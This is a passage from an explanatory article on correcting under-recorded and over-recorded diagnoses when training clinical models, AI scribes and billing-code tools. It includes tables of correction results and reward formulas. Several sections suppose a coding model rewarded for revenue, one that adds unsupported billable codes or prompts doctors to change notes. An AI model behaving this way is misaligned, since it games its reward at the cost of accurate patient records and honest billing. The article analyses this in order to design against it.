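Jeong and colleagues used the blood results to estimate how the recording rate varied. They calculated c(X), the probability of having a record of the condition among people who had either a record or a disease-range result. Their simpler correction divides g, the predicted probability of a record, by c(X).

That estimates who has the condition, but a program looking for new cases only considers people without a record. For them, the probability is

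(g / c(X) − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose two people each have a 10% risk of anemia. If they had it, the first would have a 90% chance of a recorded diagnosis and the second a 30% chance. If neither has a recorded diagnosis, the first person's risk drops to 1.1% and the second's only to 7.2%. A missing diagnosis is stronger evidence that someone doesn't have a disease when their doctor would probably have recorded it.

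The researchers compared both corrections with a model trained directly on blood results. The figures are cases found per 1,000 tests:

| | Recorded diagnoses | Divided by c(X) | Corrected for people without a record | Trained on blood results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia, logistic regression | 56.8 | 59.2 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Anemia, gradient boosting | 67.1 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 89.7 |
| Kidney disease, logistic regression | 14.3 | 14.8 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
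| Kidney disease, gradient boosting | 14.3 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 15.6 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Diabetes, gradient boosting | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16.1 | 19.4 |

For anemia, the fuller correction recovered all of the loss with logistic regression and about 60% of it with gradient boosting. For diabetes, it recovered very little with gradient boosting.

These conditions are favorable because the researchers used blood results from the whole training group to estimate c(X). When they used results from only a random tenth, the correction found 61.6 anemia cases per 1,000 tests, fewer than the 66.1 from training directly on the same results. The two approaches performed about equally well for diabetes and kidney disease. A developer who has blood results for a random sample may therefore gain little from the correction. Jeong and colleagues also treated every recorded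 diagnosis as true, so their test can't show how well the correction would work when there is upcoding.

Kumar and colleagues checked a similar correction against charts. Of the 1,329,120 US veterans in their data, 1.85% had a code for self-harm. Their method sorts the coded cases into subtypes and estimates how common each subtype is among people without the code. It estimated the true share at 10.46%.

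Four reviewers then read the charts of 97 veterans without a self-harm code, spread evenly across the model's predicted probabilities. They found 39 cases of self-harm, compared with about 48 implied by the model's probabilities. Adjusting for this lowered the overall estimate considerably, to 7.91%. By that estimate, codes captured only about 23% of the self-harm documented in the records. The review covered only veterans without a code, so it could not have found false codes.

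Developers also need reviewed charts to judge the corrected model. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, warn that accuracy estimates from this kind of data "can be wildly inaccurate".

Other corrections deal with unequal testing. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied kidney disease in British records, where people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a particular urine test within six months. They modeled the disease as progressing from an early to a late stage, and used each person's test history to estimate the chance of an undiagnosed case. They then estimated how many people without diabetes would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as they tested people with diabetes.

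In simulations, the under-tested group had 1.34 times as many cases as an uncorrected model predicted, and the correction brought this ratio to 1.02. With real records, the ratio went from 1.55 to 1.01. But nobody can observe the diagnoses that extra testing would have produced, so the result from real records depends on the method's assumptions, including that the tests are always right. The method works from test results, so it would not correct for abnormal results that doctors don't code.

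### Cleaning the text and marking its sources

Language models need other corrections, because they learn wording as well as diagnoses. Removing repeated passages is the easiest. In experiments by Cahoon and colleagues and by Landi and colleagues, models did about as well with much less text. Neither team tested whether this made a model less likely to use billable phrases, and removing repeats still leaves one copy of each.

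To do more, the developer has to know where the text came from. Record software could mark each passage as typed, templated, copied or drafted by AI. It could also store who added each diagnosis and why, for example at a visit, after a query from documentation staff, or during a chart review. In training, the developer could then give each word a weight v:

L = − Σ vₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

With a weight of zero on templated text, the model could use a template as context without learning to write it.

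Choosing the weights is hard because queries lead to sound diagnoses like Carol's as well as unsupported ones. Suppose that among 1,000 women with a low hemoglobin, doctors wrote the anemia phrase unprompted for 300, wrote it after a query for another 300, and left it out for 400. Ordinary training would teach the model to use the phrase 60% of the time. Leaving out the 300 prompted notes would lower this to 43%, and counting them as notes without the phrase would lower it to 30%. Any of these figures could be wrong. If clinicians reviewed a sample and found half of the prompted diagnoses sound, the best estimate would be 45%, assuming the doctors were right about everyone else.

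Deleting diagnoses that appear only in chart reviews or home assessments would make some sick people look healthy. If clinicians checked a sample and confirmed 60%, the developer could instead count each of these diagnoses as 0.6 of a case. That would correct the average but treat well-supported and doubtful diagnoses alike. It also wouldn't make insurers comparable, because members whose charts nobody searched would still have fewer recorded diagnoses.

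These weights are proposals, and much of the information needed to set them may be missing. Cahoon and colleagues showed that the record software's logs can identify templated and copied text, but the logs may not contain the reason for a diagnosis.

### Changing the fine-tuning examples and the reward

The developer of an AI scribe could fine-tune it on new notes instead of signed ones. Clinicians would write these notes without billing prompts, for a colleague who will take over the patient's care. For Ruth, they might write that her hemoglobin fell from 12.0 to 8.6, that she was dizzy on standing, and that she started iron. Such notes would be expensive, and doctors who have documented for billing for years may still use billing phrases out of habit.

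Developers of coding tools can require evidence for each diagnosis code. Cook and colleagues trained their model to give a reason for each code and to point to the supporting lines of the note. On synthetic notes, its F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when it also had to identify the right lines. Developers could reward only codes with such evidence. But Dee's note would pass because it contains the billable phrase, so they would also have to require a symptom, a test result or a treatment.

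A reward can also penalize unsupported codes directly. Let p be the probability that the chart supports a code, F the penalty for adding an unsupported code, and M the penalty for missing a supported one. Adding the code has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it out costs p × M. The tool does better by adding the code whenever

p > F / (F + M)

If the penalties are equal, the tool adds any code that is more likely right than wrong, which in Erin's case is the same as following the chart. If F is twice M, the tool adds a code only when its probability of being right is above two-thirds. The formula doesn't include payment, so it gives the tool no incentive to leave out a diagnosis that lowers the bill.

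A very large penalty would bring back under-recording. If F were nine times M, the tool would leave out a diagnosis even when there was an 85% chance that the chart supported it.

Someone also has to decide which codes the chart supports. If the developer trains an automated judge on past bills, or relies on reviewers whose employer gains from higher or lower payment, their decisions can reintroduce the payment objective. To avoid this, clinicians would have to review charts with and without the code, using clinical criteria and not knowing how each answer would affect payment.

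### Separate models for care and billing

A hospital could use one model to draft notes and advise on care, and another to propose billing codes. If the developer rewarded the coding model for revenue, that reward would not directly train the care model.

Both models would still learn from the same records, however. If doctors had used the anemia phrase in 60% of notes when only 45% justified it, each model would learn the 60% rate. The models also don't stay separate in daily use. A coding tool that detects Beth's low hemoglobin has to prompt her doctor to change the note, because a coder can't supply the diagnosis. The next care model would then train on the changed note.

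Separate models therefore don't correct distortion already in the record, and they prevent new distortion only if the billing tool can't influence the notes. A hospital could keep a copy of each note from before any billing prompt and train the care model on that copy. This would leave out the phrase a prompt added to Dee's chart, but it would also leave out Carol's correct diagnosis unless a clinician reviewed the additions.

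### Which correction addresses which problem

No single correction covers missing codes, false codes, padded text and a biased reward, so a developer would usually have to combine several:

| Correction | Missing codes | False codes | Padded text | Biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on lab results | Yes, if testing doesn't depend on the doctor | Yes | No | Only if the reward also uses them |
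| Train on clinicians' chart reviews | Yes, if they also read charts without the code | Yes, if they apply clinical criteria | No | Only if the reward also uses them |
| Require several sources to agree | Partly, if the rule doesn't insist on a code | Mostly | No | No |
| Divide by a constant recording rate | On average, but the ranking stays the same | No, and it can make them worse | No | No |
| Use a recording rate that varies by patient | Partly, with outside data to estimate it | No | No | No |
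| Remove repeated text | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mark and weight text and diagnoses by source | No | Partly, if clinicians check a sample | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune on specially written notes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Penalize unsupported and missed codes | Yes, if reviewers look for missed ones | Yes | No | Yes, if the reviewers have no stake in payment |
| Separate care and billing models | No | No | No | For the care model only |
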